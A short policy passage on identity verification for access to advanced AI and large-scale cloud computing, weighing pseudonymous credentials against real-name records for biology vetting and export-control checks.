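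Abuse is easier to trace without a central store of names when users belong to an organisation. A security firm, for example, can apply under its own name and give each employee a credential that only the firm can match to a person. Anonymity is less useful in advanced biology, because vetting there depends on knowing the laboratory, the project and the supervisor. Even then, the AI company can leave the passport with an issuer and keep only the confirmation of identity.

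Cloud companies should record the real names of customers who buy very large amounts of computing power. Nearly all of these customers are companies, whose names are usually on a public register already. Export rules depend on who owns and controls them, which a pseudonym would conceal. The cloud company can delete its copies of directors' passports after checking them, because an investigator will need the names and ownership records but seldom the photographs.
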